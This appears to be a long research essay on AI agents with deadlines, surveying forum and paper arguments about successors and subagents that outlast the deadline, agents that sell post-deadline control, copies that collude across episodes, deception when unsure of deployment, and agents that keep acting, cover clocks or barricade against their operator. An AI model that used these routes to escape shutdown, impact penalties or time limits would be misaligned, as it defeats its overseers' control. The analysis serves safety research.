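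An agent can't get a helper better than itself by copying itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the law professor Peter Salib, disputes the standard story that an AI will improve itself as soon as it can because greater ability serves almost any goal. The paper is often cited for the reply that an agent training a new system faces its own alignment problem, since it has to get that system to do what the agent wants. A defender of a different shutdown design used this point to argue that faithful copies are easy to make but altered successors are hard.

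This is a good reason to expect fewer successors, but we can infer little from it about when those successors would stop. A disobedient successor matters to an agent with a deadline only until T. One supporter of building agents that seek their own shutdown expected such an agent to give its successors the same wish, for the same reasons that people had given it one. A critic answered that people had those reasons because they cared what the agent would do, and that nothing in the agent's own goal made it care what a different agent did later. For an agent with a deadline, the critic is right about the time after T, when nothing a successor does affects the agent's goal.

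The agent may also build no successor at all. One forum writer imagined a short-sighted AI hacking into a missile system, and pointed out that it wouldn't make a longer-lived copy of itself if doing so lowered its chance of success from 94 to 93 per cent. The agent has reason to build a successor only if the successor's help before the deadline outweighs the effort of building it, though on any task that isn't easy, it usually does.

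### Successors that plan too far ahead

A better defence of the deadline starts from R(s) rather than c(s). In an online discussion of how to confine an AI system, a commenter suggested specifying that the agent cares about the world for only k steps. The commenter argued, much as EulersApprentice did about discounts, that the agent would have an incentive to keep this safeguard when it modified itself, because planning for the far future would probably worsen its results in the near future.

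This is correct, and the loss can be large. Suppose the broomstick's goal is changed so that it earns 1 for every bucket poured before 1 pm. At noon it builds a helper that can pour one bucket a minute. Fitting the helper with a clock takes thirty seconds, in which it could have poured half a bucket. A channel from the river would deliver far more water than any broomstick, but it takes three hours to dig, so it would not be finished by 1 pm.

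| Helper | What it does before 1 pm | Buckets by 1 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 1 pm | Pours, after thirty seconds' delay | 59.5 |
| Counts all future buckets equally | Digs the channel | 0 |
| Pours for ever and looks one minute ahead | Pours | 60 |
| Counts buckets until 1 pm, then all later ones | Pours, after thirty seconds' delay | 59.5 |

The broomstick would not build the helper that counts all future buckets equally, because by doing so it would lose sixty buckets to save half of one. A deadline therefore gives an agent some reason to avoid far-sighted successors, and any account of the successor problem that ignores this is too pessimistic.

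But the broomstick builds a helper that pours forever and never looks more than a minute ahead, rather than one that stops at 1 pm, because the first helper needs no clock and wastes no time. This helper doesn't scheme much, but it will still flood the workshop because it never stops pouring.

The near-term loss also gives less protection as the deadline approaches. Suppose a far-sighted helper spends only part of its time on distant projects. The broomstick prefers it to the stopping helper if that part is less than the thirty seconds that the clock takes. Thirty seconds is less than 1 per cent of the time remaining at noon, 10 per cent at 12:55 and half at 12:59. An agent near its deadline will therefore accept a helper that does a good deal of long-term planning in order to save a little effort.

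A far-sighted helper may not sacrifice any pouring before 1 pm. If it expects the broomstick to check on it and scrap it for digging, its best long-term plan is to pour as hard as it can until then. The broomstick cares only about the pouring, so it has no reason to check what the helper plans to do afterwards. People hoped a deadline would prevent this kind of patient deception, but here the overseer is the broomstick, which doesn't mind being deceived about the afternoon.

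The commenter who proposed the k-step limit also pointed out that the agent has to know k, and that a slightly larger k may change its behaviour abruptly. If a search for ways to manipulate its operators succeeds only on the last step, an agent with one more step than its predecessor might find it worthwhile to attack them, though the predecessor had never considered it. Designers who lengthened the limit cautiously and checked each version might still get no warning. The same applies to a successor that inherits the limit.

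### A second goal after the deadline

In the table, the helper that stops at 1 pm and the one that turns to all later buckets at 1 pm both earn 59.5. In general, if a successor serves the agent well until T, adding an instruction to pursue some other goal from then on doesn't change its value to the agent, as long as the instruction doesn't worsen its performance before T. The theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved about realistic agents is consistent with this change, because it guarantees only value under the original utility function.

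Such a successor can start preparing for its second goal before T. Suppose it puts the deadline goal first in every choice and uses the later goal only to break ties. When two ways of pouring fill the cauldron equally well, it picks the one that leaves it with more tools or more access. These choices never make the cauldron less full before 1 pm, so the agent that built the successor loses nothing under its own objective. The agent's incentive to avoid near-term losses therefore protects its score until T, but that score may leave out much of what people want to protect, even before T.

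Another forum commenter argued that an agent that plans at least two steps ahead has an incentive to keep its goal, because a new goal might lead it to take a bad second step. It can safely adopt a new goal that recommends the same second step. In the commenter's example, a paperclip maker that has run out of wire loses nothing by changing its goal while it waits, as long as the old goal is back when the wire arrives. An agent still running after its deadline is permanently idle in this sense, because every action it could take has the same value, including turning itself into something else.

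Having the agent aim at its own shutdown after T does not help either. When the newcomer to LessWrong suggested this for the money-making agent, a reader objected that such an agent would simply be changing objectives at a set time, and that ending the world might be the surest way for it to stay switched off. The newcomer thought that unlikely. Either way, the agent's behaviour after T would depend entirely on the second goal, not on the deadline.

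### Armstrong's objection

The reader who brought up minions in a comment on the satisficer post had already discussed the problem in a 2009 essay. Armstrong set it out in general terms in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). He wrote that installing an off button is trivial and that an AI can be motivated to let people press it. But the AI may have made subagents by then, and turning off the original does little to stop them. Even an AI that wants to shut itself down has no reason to want its subagents shut down too.

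Subagents can also get around limits other than time. An AI told to achieve something with a limited budget of computing cycles or energy can use part of that budget to build a subagent that has the same goal but no limit. An AI confined to a box and allowed only to answer questions can stay in the box while arranging for someone to build an unconfined copy. A few months later, Armstrong wrote in *Tackling the subagent problem* that an AI could achieve many possible goals by building a powerful subagent that takes over the surroundings.

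He later summarized the objection as "Create a subagent and turn yourself off" in a comment on a proposal that penalized an agent for the time it took. If the subagent is powerful enough, the agent's best policy may be to build it and shut down at the first step, which keeps the time penalty close to zero.

This objection is stronger than the one from indifference. If a designer limits how long the agent itself may run, an unlimited successor is worth more to the agent than a limited one, because it can keep producing utility without penalty. If the designer instead limits which events count, an unlimited successor is worth no more than a limited one, and the choice depends only on the resources each requires and on side deals. Armstrong's suggested repair moves a design from the first situation to the second by replacing the utility function with a reward for past achievements, so that the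 agent gains nothing by controlling the future beyond T. This removes the incentive to build a lasting subagent but doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid building one.

The most detailed version of the objection concerns a different safety measure. An impact penalty lowers an agent's score when it changes the world too much, and one common kind measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Armstrong's series *Subagents and impact measures* examines how an agent could escape such penalties by building another agent. The main post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), uses a robot in a world of squares. The robot is rewarded if any robot reaches a blue button, and penalized when its own ability to reach a red button changes. It can assemble a second robot from three loose parts nearby.

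In one version, the penalty compares the robot's position after each move with where it would have been had it done nothing that turn. The robot builds the second robot without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and act without restriction afterwards, and only then attaches the legs. None of these steps changes how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so none is penalized. After that, the first robot does nothing, which by definition carries no penalty, while the second robot moves freely.

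A stricter version compares the robot's position with a world in which it had done nothing from the start. The second robot then has to keep to some restrictions, and the first has to give up some control. If the first robot could make the second obey by shouting "go south!", it could get the red button pressed at once, and the penalty would count that ability. Armstrong's extreme case is a subagent that carries the original agent locked inside it and has promised to obey in circumstances that will never arise. He found that subagents let an agent become stronger than this penalty was meant to allow, though they didn't let it become weaker. He concluded that the agent can escape the penalty by restricting itself, because the penalty depends on what the agent itself could do in future.

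Giving up control of a successor is easier for an agent with a deadline than for the robot with the penalty. The robot loses control that it might have used, while the agent loses nothing it values by letting the successor go at T. The agent therefore has no reason to design a successor that it could recall.

Forbidding successors that outlast T would require a definition of a successor. Armstrong asked whether a company is one, or an employee whom the AI has persuaded, or a thousand bits of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it might be a sculpture or a slow computer. The best definition he had found was something that plans and reacts, for example by diverting a meteor so that it has little effect on the Earth instead of a large one. An AI could get round this by building subagents that don't react in the way the definition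 specifies.

Readers of the 2015 post proposed less drastic measures. One suggested keeping an AI from reading its own source code, since people are intelligent but can't build copies of their own minds. Armstrong agreed this was possible, but thought an AI might learn about itself by watching itself run, and that a world able to build one AI would have plenty of tools for building others.

### Selling the time after the deadline

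An agent with a deadline can also build successors for someone else's purposes rather than its own. It has things that will still exist after T, such as equipment, passwords and influence over people. It places no value on them from T onwards, but they may be very valuable to anyone with a longer horizon.

Suppose a neighbour wants the workshop from 1 pm and offers to pour two buckets at 12:30 in exchange for the keys. Fetching the keys takes the broomstick a minute, in which it could have poured one bucket, so it gains a bucket overall and accepts. It would accept the same offer if the neighbour wanted the whole village and the keys opened every door, because the harm comes after 1 pm. If several neighbours bid against each other, they might offer more buckets, but with only one neighbour the broomstick would never hold out for more than the bucket it gives up.

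Holtman's factory agent let the Bribal Cat pay it to delete its correction term, but only for a bribe large enough to make up for later losses. An agent with a deadline has no such losses.

If the neighbour pays at 12:30 and the broomstick promises to hand over the keys at 1:05, then at 1:05 it has no reason to keep the promise or to break it. A careful buyer will therefore want the goods before T, or something that delivers them automatically. A forum essay describes an AI that cares only about how many stamps it collects today. Someone offers it stamps now if it can credibly ensure payment tomorrow, so it arranges for money to reach that person's account the next day, even though it doesn't care what happens then. The broomstick could also deliver automatically by building a helper that works for it until 1 pm and for the buyer afterwards. In the table, that helper tied with the one that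 stops at 1 pm. If the buyer pays more than it costs to add the buyer's goal, the broomstick does better with the helper that keeps working.

The buyer could be another AI system with a later deadline. An agent that cares until 1 pm can offer control of the hour after 1 pm to an agent that cares until 2 pm, in return for help before 1 pm. The 2 pm agent can make a similar deal with one that cares until 3 pm. Through such deals, agents with short time limits can together carry out a project that lasts all afternoon.

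Operators can also use rewards to influence what the agent builds. If Mickey credits the broomstick with one bucket for every helper that has a clock, this outweighs the half-bucket it loses by fitting the clock, so it fits clocks. This takes only a small reward, and it deserves more attention than the literature gives it. It works only if Mickey can recognise a helper and check its clock, which again raises Armstrong's question about what counts as a subagent. A neighbour can also override Mickey's incentive by offering the broomstick two buckets for a helper without a clock.

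### Agents that run on successive days

People who use a time-limited agent usually have plans that extend past its deadline, so when the day's work is done, they start another copy. The copies never interact directly, but each starts with what the previous one left behind, and some writers think this is enough for them to cooperate.

The standard example is a button in Hubinger and Mark Xu's *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021). Pressing it gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and reduces the reward of the agent in the next episode by 10. Xu and Hubinger want an agent that always presses, because refraining gives up reward now for reward later, as deception during training does. These two numbers give the following payoffs to one agent.

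| | The previous agent pressed | The previous agent refrained |
|---|---|---|
| This agent presses | −9 | 1 |
| This agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

An agent gets 1 more by pressing, whatever the previous agent did. But if all of them press, each gets −9 (apart from the first, which gets 1), and if all refrain, each gets 0. Every agent after the first would gain 9 from a deal under which nobody presses. They can't agree to one because they exist at different times, but they may not need to. If the agents know that they reason alike, each can treat its own choice as strong evidence about what the previous agent chose. Douglas Hofstadter calls cooperating on these grounds superrationality. The agent still cares only about its own episode, but it refrains because an agent like it has probably refrained already.

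Decision theories disagree about whether this is sensible:

- Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about. The previous agent's choice lies in the past and nothing can change it now, so the agent presses.
- Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken them. If the previous agent makes the same choice with probability p, refraining is worth −10(1 − p) and pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so the agent refrains when p is above 0.55. (The threshold isn't in the post.)
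- Functional and updateless decision theory have an agent choose as if it were settling what every agent with its reasoning does. With close copies, they recommend refraining.

One apparent solution is to make the agent follow causal decision theory. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this would last, because causal agents do worse than others on many such problems and so have a reason to change how they decide. But an agent with a time limit seems to have that reason only if the change would pay off before T. In the button example it can't, because the previous agent has already chosen and nothing this agent does to itself will alter that choice. A causal agent would gain by changing if someone were going to inspect it before T and reward it for having a cooperative disposition.

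Another of their examples involves the agent's existence. One button ends everything and gives the present agent 1 point. A second gives the previous agent 10 points and takes 1 point from the present agent. Since the present agent already exists, it seems better off pressing the first button. But the previous agent may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and in that case it gets to exist by being an agent that presses the second. An agent convinced by this argument would serve its predecessor's interests even though its own goal doesn't include them.

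As a remedy, Xu and Hubinger tentatively propose a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent always defects against its copies and tries to cheat on any deal of this kind. The agent must also never become, or create, an agent that lacks the theory. This last requirement raises the successor problem again, and a deadline doesn't help to meet it. One commenter thought that making an agent reliably dumb in these ways might be about as hard as aligning it.

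In the replies to the money-making proposal, two participants disagreed about whether a series of one-day traders would prepare for each other. One argued that they would, because today's trader makes more if yesterday's set up a profitable position, and that they may start to accumulate power. Using a different agent every day would prevent this but lose the gains. The other replied that the first trader's score is final at the end of the first day, so nothing the second trader does can raise it. The first participant then proposed comparing a design that maximises each day's return with one that plans ten days ahead on the assumption that a copy will replace it every morning. This participant argued that the second design should earn more per day over a hundred days, so training that rewards daily returns ought to produce it. The reply was that any single trader in the series can take what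 its predecessor left and prepare nothing for its successor.

Suppose that preparing costs a trader 1 today and gives tomorrow's trader 10. A series of traders that always prepares earns 9 a day, and a series that never prepares earns 0. A single trader that defects from a cooperative series earns 10. A third participant suggested scoring each strategy by what it earns in a market it has shaped, minus the most that any strategy could earn in that market. Preparing then scores 9 − 10 = −1. Not preparing scores 0, because no strategy could earn more in the market it creates. Long-term cooperation therefore loses on this measure unless the traders can set traps. If yesterday's trader leaves a position that costs 5 to anyone who fails to prepare, a defector earns only 5, so preparing is the best strategy and also scores 0. The participants doubted that anyone could build such a trap through ordinary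 share dealing, though an AI with more ways of acting on the world might manage it.

Each side was right about the selection process it had in mind. If the owners compare whole series of traders and keep the richest, they will keep the ones that cooperate. Training that adjusts each choice according to that day's result, taking the previous days as given, favours defection. A later commenter on the button post made the same distinction between current training methods. Policy-gradient training, which strengthens individual actions that led to reward, should teach a reward-seeking agent to defect in dilemmas like these if similar ones come up during training. Methods that copy the most successful members of a population might teach the agent to collude. The commenter was less confident that agents would stay that way, and expected long-term values to prevail in systems that reason at length.

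## Why an agent unsure of the time keeps acting

An agent can never be certain that its deadline has passed, although the case for a deadline assumes that it can tell. Clocks stop, run fast and get reset. At 1:30, a broomstick that reads the workshop clock correctly still has to allow a small chance that it is really 12:50, which is enough to keep it pouring.

### Why the probability drops out

Let p be the probability the agent gives to the deadline T still being ahead. For any action a, let E(a) be the utility the agent expects from a if T is still ahead. If T has passed, no action affects the agent's utility, which then has some fixed expected value C. The expected utility of a is therefore

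p × E(a) + (1 − p) × C.

The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action ranks highest. The first term multiplies every E(a) by p, which shrinks the gaps between actions but doesn't change their order unless p is exactly zero, when all actions tie. If another bucket would raise the chance of a full cauldron by 0.0002 when there is still time, then at p = 0.001 it is worth 0.0000002. That is still more than resting adds, which is nothing, so the broomstick pours another bucket.

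Linda Linsefors, who proposed penalising an agent for the time it spends on a task, noted that an agent with any doubt about whether it has reached T will keep maximising for the worlds in which it hasn't, because only those worlds count. Linsefors added that the agent's behaviour will become crazier as those worlds become less likely.

The craziness comes from E(a), which depends on what the agent has seen. Imagine that the broomstick starts with no idea whether it is before or after 1 pm, and then looks at several clocks that all read 1:30. Each clock has a one in a thousand chance of showing this by an ordinary fault when it is really earlier than 1 pm. There is also a one in a million chance that Mickey has put every clock forward to make the broomstick stop early. (The figures are invented.)

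| Clocks reading 1:30 | Probability that it is still before 1 pm | Share of that probability in which Mickey changed the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001 | 0.1 per cent |
| Two | 0.000002 | 50 per cent |
| Three | 0.000001 | 99.9 per cent |

After seeing one clock that shows its time is up, the broomstick plans for a world in which the clock is faulty, so it keeps pouring as before. After seeing three, it plans for a world in which Mickey is trying to trick it and may be on his way to empty the cauldron. Barricading the door makes sense in that world, but Mickey has actually come to put the bucket away.

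Adding a fourth clock wouldn't help. If Mickey had changed the other clocks, he would have changed that one too, so p stays at about one in a million. Better clocks first rule out the ordinary reasons the time might be wrong, and the agent then acts on the outlandish ones. Asking the broomstick for the time wouldn't expose the problem either, because its beliefs are accurate. It could nail the door shut while truthfully reporting that it is almost certainly 1:30.

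At 12:30, the broomstick has no reason to prevent any of this. A rule to keep pouring after the clocks show one o'clock helps in the rare case where they are fast, and does no harm by the broomstick's own objective in every other case.

### Which agents this applies to

This argument requires an agent that can be uncertain about the time, and many planning programs can't be. A program that takes the step number as given and calculates backwards from step n assigns no probability to that number being wrong, and it has nothing left to maximise after step n. That may be adequate for folding laundry or playing a board game, but if the step counter is wrong, the program can't use other evidence about the time to correct it.

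One participant in an online discussion of short-horizon agents objected that designers can't put the current time into an agent's description of the world, only an impression of the time based on what the agent has observed. The reply was that this is true of any fact a goal refers to, such as whether an athlete has won a medal. That is correct, and the clock problem resembles Arbital's cauldron problem. The broomstick keeps working before 1 pm because the cauldron might not be full, and after 1 pm because it might not be 1 pm yet. A general reasoner that follows Cromwell's rule never gives such a claim a probability of exactly 1, so it always has both doubts.

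### How doubt turns a deadline into a discount

Russell and Subramanian studied a related problem, in which the agent knows the time but not the deadline. They call this a stochastic deadline. The agent has a probability distribution over deadline times, and the utility of what it does is averaged over that distribution. Sometimes a signal called a herald warns that the deadline is close. Without one, they write, the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Their example is a researcher who must decide whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk a rival publishing first.

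Only the time left until the deadline T matters to the agent, so being unsure of the time has the same effect as being unsure of the deadline. In both cases, the agent weights a future reward by the probability that T will not have passed by then. With a perfect clock, this weight drops from 1 to 0 at T, but with an imperfect clock it falls gradually and never quite reaches 0. The agent therefore hurries before T, in case it has less time than it thinks, and keeps acting after T because future rewards still have some weight.

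A sloping weight is a form of discounting, so the fixed deadline loses its main advantage over a discount, which was that late payoffs were worth exactly zero. In EulersApprentice's example, taking over the world was worth about 10³⁰ times an agent's ordinary production of paperclips. If the takeover needs six months and T is this afternoon, an agent with a perfect clock ignores it. An agent that doubts its clock should give up ordinary production for the takeover whenever

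(probability that T is still ahead in six months) × 10³⁰ > 1.

(This calculation isn't in the post.) The agent would refuse only if it put the chance that it had misread the date, or misunderstood which date its designers meant, below one in 10³⁰. It is hard to see how evidence could justify that much confidence.

The problem is much smaller for the broomstick, whose utility cannot exceed 1. If ordinary pouring already gives it 0.999, a long scheme can add at most 0.001, and only in the unlikely event that there is time for it. A ceiling on utility therefore protects against an agent giving up a lot to gamble on the clock being wrong, but not against it persisting when it loses nothing by doing so.

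### Charging the agent for acting late

The broomstick would stop if acting after the deadline cost it something. Let g be what it gains from acting if T is still ahead, and k what it loses from acting if T has passed. Acting is then worth

p × g − (1 − p) × k,

and resting is worth 0. The agent stops when p falls below k/(g + k).

The table shows the resulting stopping point for a broomstick whose only evidence of the time is one clock. The clock's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute, and g stays the same throughout.

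| Cost of acting late | The broomstick stops when p is below | Clock reading when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1,000 × g | 0.999 | About 12:57 |
| k = g | 0.5 | 1:00 |
| k = g/1,000 | About 0.001 | About 1:03 |
| k = g/1,000,000 | About 0.000001 | About 1:05 |
| k = 0 | 0 | Never |

The bell curve makes a tiny cost look more effective than it would be in practice, because real clocks occasionally fail altogether. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that the clock is hours out in either direction, p stays near 0.000005 at a reading of 1:30, and the broomstick in the fourth row is still pouring. To design a cost that works, designers have to know how sure the agent can ever become that T has passed.

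*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes a similar threshold for machines that decide under time pressure. It considers two actions and two possible states of the world, where the value of each outcome may fall with delay. The probability at which the machine should switch actions rises as the reward for acting correctly falls. The broomstick's threshold rises in the same way, because g shrinks as the cauldron fills. When g has fallen from k to a hundredth of k, the threshold has risen from 0.5 to 0.99, so a broomstick that has nearly finished its job stops readily.

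The paper also notes that a machine rarely has to act at once and can pause to think further. The broomstick could use a pause to check the clock. At p = 0.5 and k = g, acting and resting are both worth 0, but a broomstick with a perfect clock could act only when it is early, which is worth g/2. When k = 0, no clock reading would change the agent's decision about whether to stop, so it has no reason to find out whether it should have finished. It may still want a clock to plan its work before T.

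However, an agent that loses k by acting after T cares about what happens after T. This violates Russell and Subramanian's definition of a deadline, under which nothing the agent does afterwards affects its utility. How much this matters depends on what the penalty covers. If it covers only the agent's own actions, the broomstick can hand the bucket to a helper at 12:59, and the helper can pour without triggering the penalty, in case the clocks are fast. To prevent this, the penalty must also cover helpers' actions, so the designers must define a helper. If the penalty covers the damage rather than the pouring, the broomstick has a reason to control the workshop all afternoon to keep the floor dry, so long-range plans become worthwhile again.

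### Ignoring small probabilities

Another remedy is to have the agent treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. With a cutoff of 0.00001, the broomstick that has seen three clocks would treat p as zero. Every action would then tie, so it might still keep pouring. To stop, it needs a second rule, such as one forum participant's suggestion that an agent should minimise its energy use once it can do no better.

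The cutoff is hard to choose. In the example with the clocks, p never falls below one in a million, so a cutoff of one in ten million would never take effect. A high cutoff that applies to everything makes the agent careless in other ways, because the agent will ignore small risks of fire as well as small chances that the clock is wrong.

The result also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, so an agent that applied a one-in-a-million cutoff to each sequence would ignore every possible outcome. The designers would have to apply the cutoff to the single question of whether T has passed, and make sure the agent doesn't split that question into "the clock is 31 minutes fast", "the clock is 32 minutes fast" and so on.

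Even then, the agent may learn to avoid clocks. Before it stops, it still cares about the worlds in which T is ahead, and in those worlds any clock that makes it stop is wrong. A single look at the clock is acceptable by the agent's own standard, because the chance of stopping too early is below the cutoff. But a broomstick that looks once a second for an hour takes that chance 3,600 times. If the chance is just under 0.00001 each time, the total could be almost 3.6 per cent, which is well above the cutoff, and the broomstick would do better to cover the clock. The true total would usually be much lower, since a clock that is right at one moment is probably right at the next. Still, the cutoff gives the broomstick a reason to avoid checking the time, which a penalty would encourage it to do.

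Arbital's remedy for doubts about the cauldron was to accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. After the deadline, if the cauldron was almost certainly full at 1 pm, every policy meets this threshold, including flooding the workshop. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that it was full, no policy does, because at p = 0.001 even a successful pour raises the expected utility to just 0.3007. The broomstick's next action then depends on its instructions for when no policy qualifies. If it is instructed to take the best policy available, it pours.

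In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger mention a more drastic version of the cutoff, an existing design in which the agent plans using only its most probable model of the world. They thought this might stop an agent from reasoning about where or when it might be. A commenter replied that it would help only if the agent thought it might be in a simulation but probably wasn't. Relying on the most probable model can also mislead an agent about the time. If the agent gives 40 per cent probability to a model in which T has passed, and 30 per cent to each of two models in which it hasn't, it will plan as if T has passed, although it believes the opposite is more likely.

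### When doubt makes a short-sighted agent serve later times

Uncertainty about time can also make an agent hold back. The original version of Xu and Hubinger's button rewards the agent that presses it and harms the next one. They want an agent that always presses it. In another version, pressing gives the present agent a reward of 1 and takes 10 from every agent after step 1000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 and cares only about its own step should press.

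If the agent doesn't know which step it is at, the harm might fall on itself. Let q be the probability it gives to being past step 1000. Pressing is then worth

1 − 10q,

so the agent refrains when q is above 10 per cent. An agent that thinks every step of the run equally likely to be the present one will refrain if the run is longer than 1,111 steps (a figure that follows from theirs). Its goal is as short-sighted as ever. It protects later agents because it might be one of them.

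Xu and Hubinger compare this with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. They illustrate it with a game between two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, each loses 1. When there is a 50 per cent chance that the game swaps their actions, and only one defects, each expects the average of 2 and −1, which is 0.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 0.5 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to defect.

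The same reasoning could lead to deception. An agent that isn't sure whether it is still in training or already deployed may behave well because it would gain more from doing so in training than it would lose in deployment. Its overseers would see good behaviour in training but learn little about what the agent will do once it is sure it has been deployed.

Xu and Hubinger suggest a "dumb decision theory" that would rule this out by having the agent always think it knows who it is. A commenter objected that an agent can be quite certain that it is in a simulation. The designers need an agent that is certain of one specific, true account of its origins, and the commenter doubted that anyone could yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. A later comment added that training might not discourage such reasoning much, since an agent that acts on it will often do what training rewards anyway.

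### What an agent without a clock should believe

An agent may have no clock, or may resume with no memory of how long it has been running. This is plausible, because current language models are bad at estimating how long their own work takes. Such an agent still needs a value for p if acting late is penalized.

Philosophers discuss a similar case called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. Some say a half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. Others say a third, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings follow heads.

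An agent with a deadline can sidestep much of this dispute by evaluating its rule for the whole run. Suppose it will pass through n moments before T and m moments after, all of which look the same to it, so that it has to act at every one or at none. Acting throughout is worth n × g − m × k. This is positive exactly when

n/(n + m) > k/(g + k),

which is the earlier threshold with p equal to the share of moments that come before T. Counting moments therefore gives the right decision. For example, a broomstick might run for one hour before the deadline and nine after it, with k equal to a fifth of g. The threshold is one sixth and p is one tenth, so it should rest. If it reasoned that T either has or hasn't passed and put p at a half, it would act and lose 0.8g over the ten hours.

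If the agent loses nothing by acting, the choice of method makes no difference. An agent that expects to run for a thousand years after T will assign a tiny probability to being in the hour before T, but any probability above zero is enough to keep it acting.

### Clock readings and physical time

Everything so far assumes that T is a moment in physical time, which the agent can only estimate from its clocks. The designers could instead define the deadline by the clock itself, so that rewards count until the workshop clock reads 1 pm. This removes most of the agent's uncertainty, because it only has to know what the clock shows. But it also lets the agent move its own deadline. A broomstick that earns 1 for each bucket can put the clock back an hour to earn for another hour, or stop it to earn indefinitely.

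How the broomstick tampers with the clock depends on how its objective is defined. If utility is 1 when the cauldron is full as the clock reads 1 pm, the broomstick should push the hands forward to 1 pm as soon as the cauldron looks full, before anything can go wrong. This is much less dangerous to Mickey than stopping the clock, although it may harm others who rely on the clock.

An agent with a deadline in physical time gains nothing by changing its own clock, because that doesn't change when the deadline arrives. If its objective penalizes acting late, a false clock makes it do worse on that objective. Other people may still want to change the clock to make the agent stop or keep it working. Designers can make the reading harder to forge, for instance with cryptographically signed timestamps, but an agent that cares about physical time will always have some doubt about whether the reading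 is correct. Designers can avoid this doubt by defining the deadline as a clock reading, but the agent then has a motive to control the clock.

A limit on the agent's own computing steps has a different loophole, because the agent can take very few steps itself while a helper works. Linsefors therefore preferred physical time, which passes at the same rate for the agent and its helpers, at least at ordinary speeds.

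### Relativity

According to relativity, observers moving relative to one another at very high speeds can disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so "the state of the world at T" has no single meaning. If they meet twice, they can also measure different amounts of time between the meetings. The time a clock records along its own path is called its proper time.

Linsefors considered this a serious problem for objectives that refer to physical time. Armstrong replied that the designers can simply pick a frame of reference, such as the one in which the agent is at rest when it starts, and let the deadline be every event that this frame dates at T. However the agent travels, it cannot experience more than T of its own time before it reaches the deadline. At a steady speed v, with c for the speed of light, its proper time is

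T × √(1 − v²/c²).

A broomstick that left the workshop at noon, travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, would have only 36 minutes of its own time before the deadline. To allow for wormholes, Armstrong suggested ending the period when either the frame's time or the agent's own time runs out.

A deadline in the agent's proper time alone would be worse, because the broomstick could extend its helpers' shift by taking a fast trip. At the same speed, an hour on its clock lasts 100 minutes in the workshop. With present technology, these effects matter far less than the possibility of a flat battery. Specifying the reference frame defines T but does not reduce the agent's uncertainty about whether T has passed.

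### Time travel

The derivation also assumed that nothing the agent does after T can affect what happened before T. Physics gives good reasons to think so, but an agent that follows Cromwell's rule won't be certain of it. Armstrong's *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* examines what follows for an agent with a geometric discount.

If an agent discounts value by 10 per cent a year from its start, then after about 70 years anything it achieves in the present is worth only about 0.1 per cent of what it would have been worth at the start. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that time travel is possible, Armstrong argued, the agent does best from then on to search for a way back to the beginning and do everything there. Its earlier self would agree, since it cares very little about ordinary work given up so far in the future. If the value of an achievement also keeps rising for times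 before the start, the agent has reason to search immediately, because influencing the Big Bang would be worth the most.

Seventy years may sound comfortably remote, but safety proposals use much steeper discounts. At 90 per cent a second, which Armstrong mentions as a rate that some designs might use, the agent reaches the same point after three seconds. With EulersApprentice's half-life of one second, it takes about ten. A fixed deadline is the extreme case, because ordinary work is worth nothing after T, and any chance of reaching an earlier time is worth more than that. (These comparisons are not in Armstrong's post.)

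Armstrong's correction is to change the utility function as time passes. Either at intervals or continuously, the designers cut the function off at the present and give the past a much smaller value, perhaps zero. They also compensate the agent with utility for anything it loses by the change, so it has no reason to resist. Armstrong pointed out that the agent might still build subagents to discover time travel and return to the present with extra resources. Capping the agent's utility at any one moment would reduce the value of such a visit, and the designers could raise the cap for later moments to leave the agent more freedom.

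One reader objected that 0.1 per cent was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong answered that discounting eventually overcomes any such difference, and guessed that a hundred orders of magnitude would add 10,000 years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, they would add only about 2,200 years, which strengthens his reply. At 90 per cent a second, they would add 100 seconds.

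A better objection was that the agent should consider how much an extra hour of searching raises its chance of achieving time travel, rather than the chance that time travel is possible. That increase may be close to zero. This can delay the search for a long time, but after a fixed deadline ordinary work is worth nothing, so even a tiny increase is enough to justify searching. Other readers said that a time machine might lead only to an alternate past, or that time travel would make "past" and "future" preferences meaningless. Armstrong thought that agents shouldn't discount at all, and that the correction was for designs that need a discount for practical reasons.

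The worry that an agent will doubt its clock or look for a time machine applies to agents that reason freely about how their actions might affect the whole history of the world. In a separate discussion of deadlines, a forum writer observed that every reinforcement-learning algorithm the writer knew of treats past reward as fixed. An agent that assumes this will not look for a time machine. Similarly, an agent that takes its step number as given will not doubt its clock.

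For those agents, Armstrong's correction removes the incentive to return to the past but doesn't address the possibility that the clock is wrong. At 1:30, the corrected broomstick no longer cares about returning to 12:50. But it still assigns some probability to the time being 12:50, in which case the ten minutes before the deadline are still ahead and count in full.

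## Designs that change the objective or fix the end of the task

Linsefors's time penalty lets the agent choose its own deadline and charges it for the time it takes. The agent picks a finishing time T as part of its plan, and it maximises

U(T) − λT,

where U(T) is the utility of the state of the world at T, and λ is a price per minute that the designers set. U must have an upper limit, so that further work eventually adds less than it costs.

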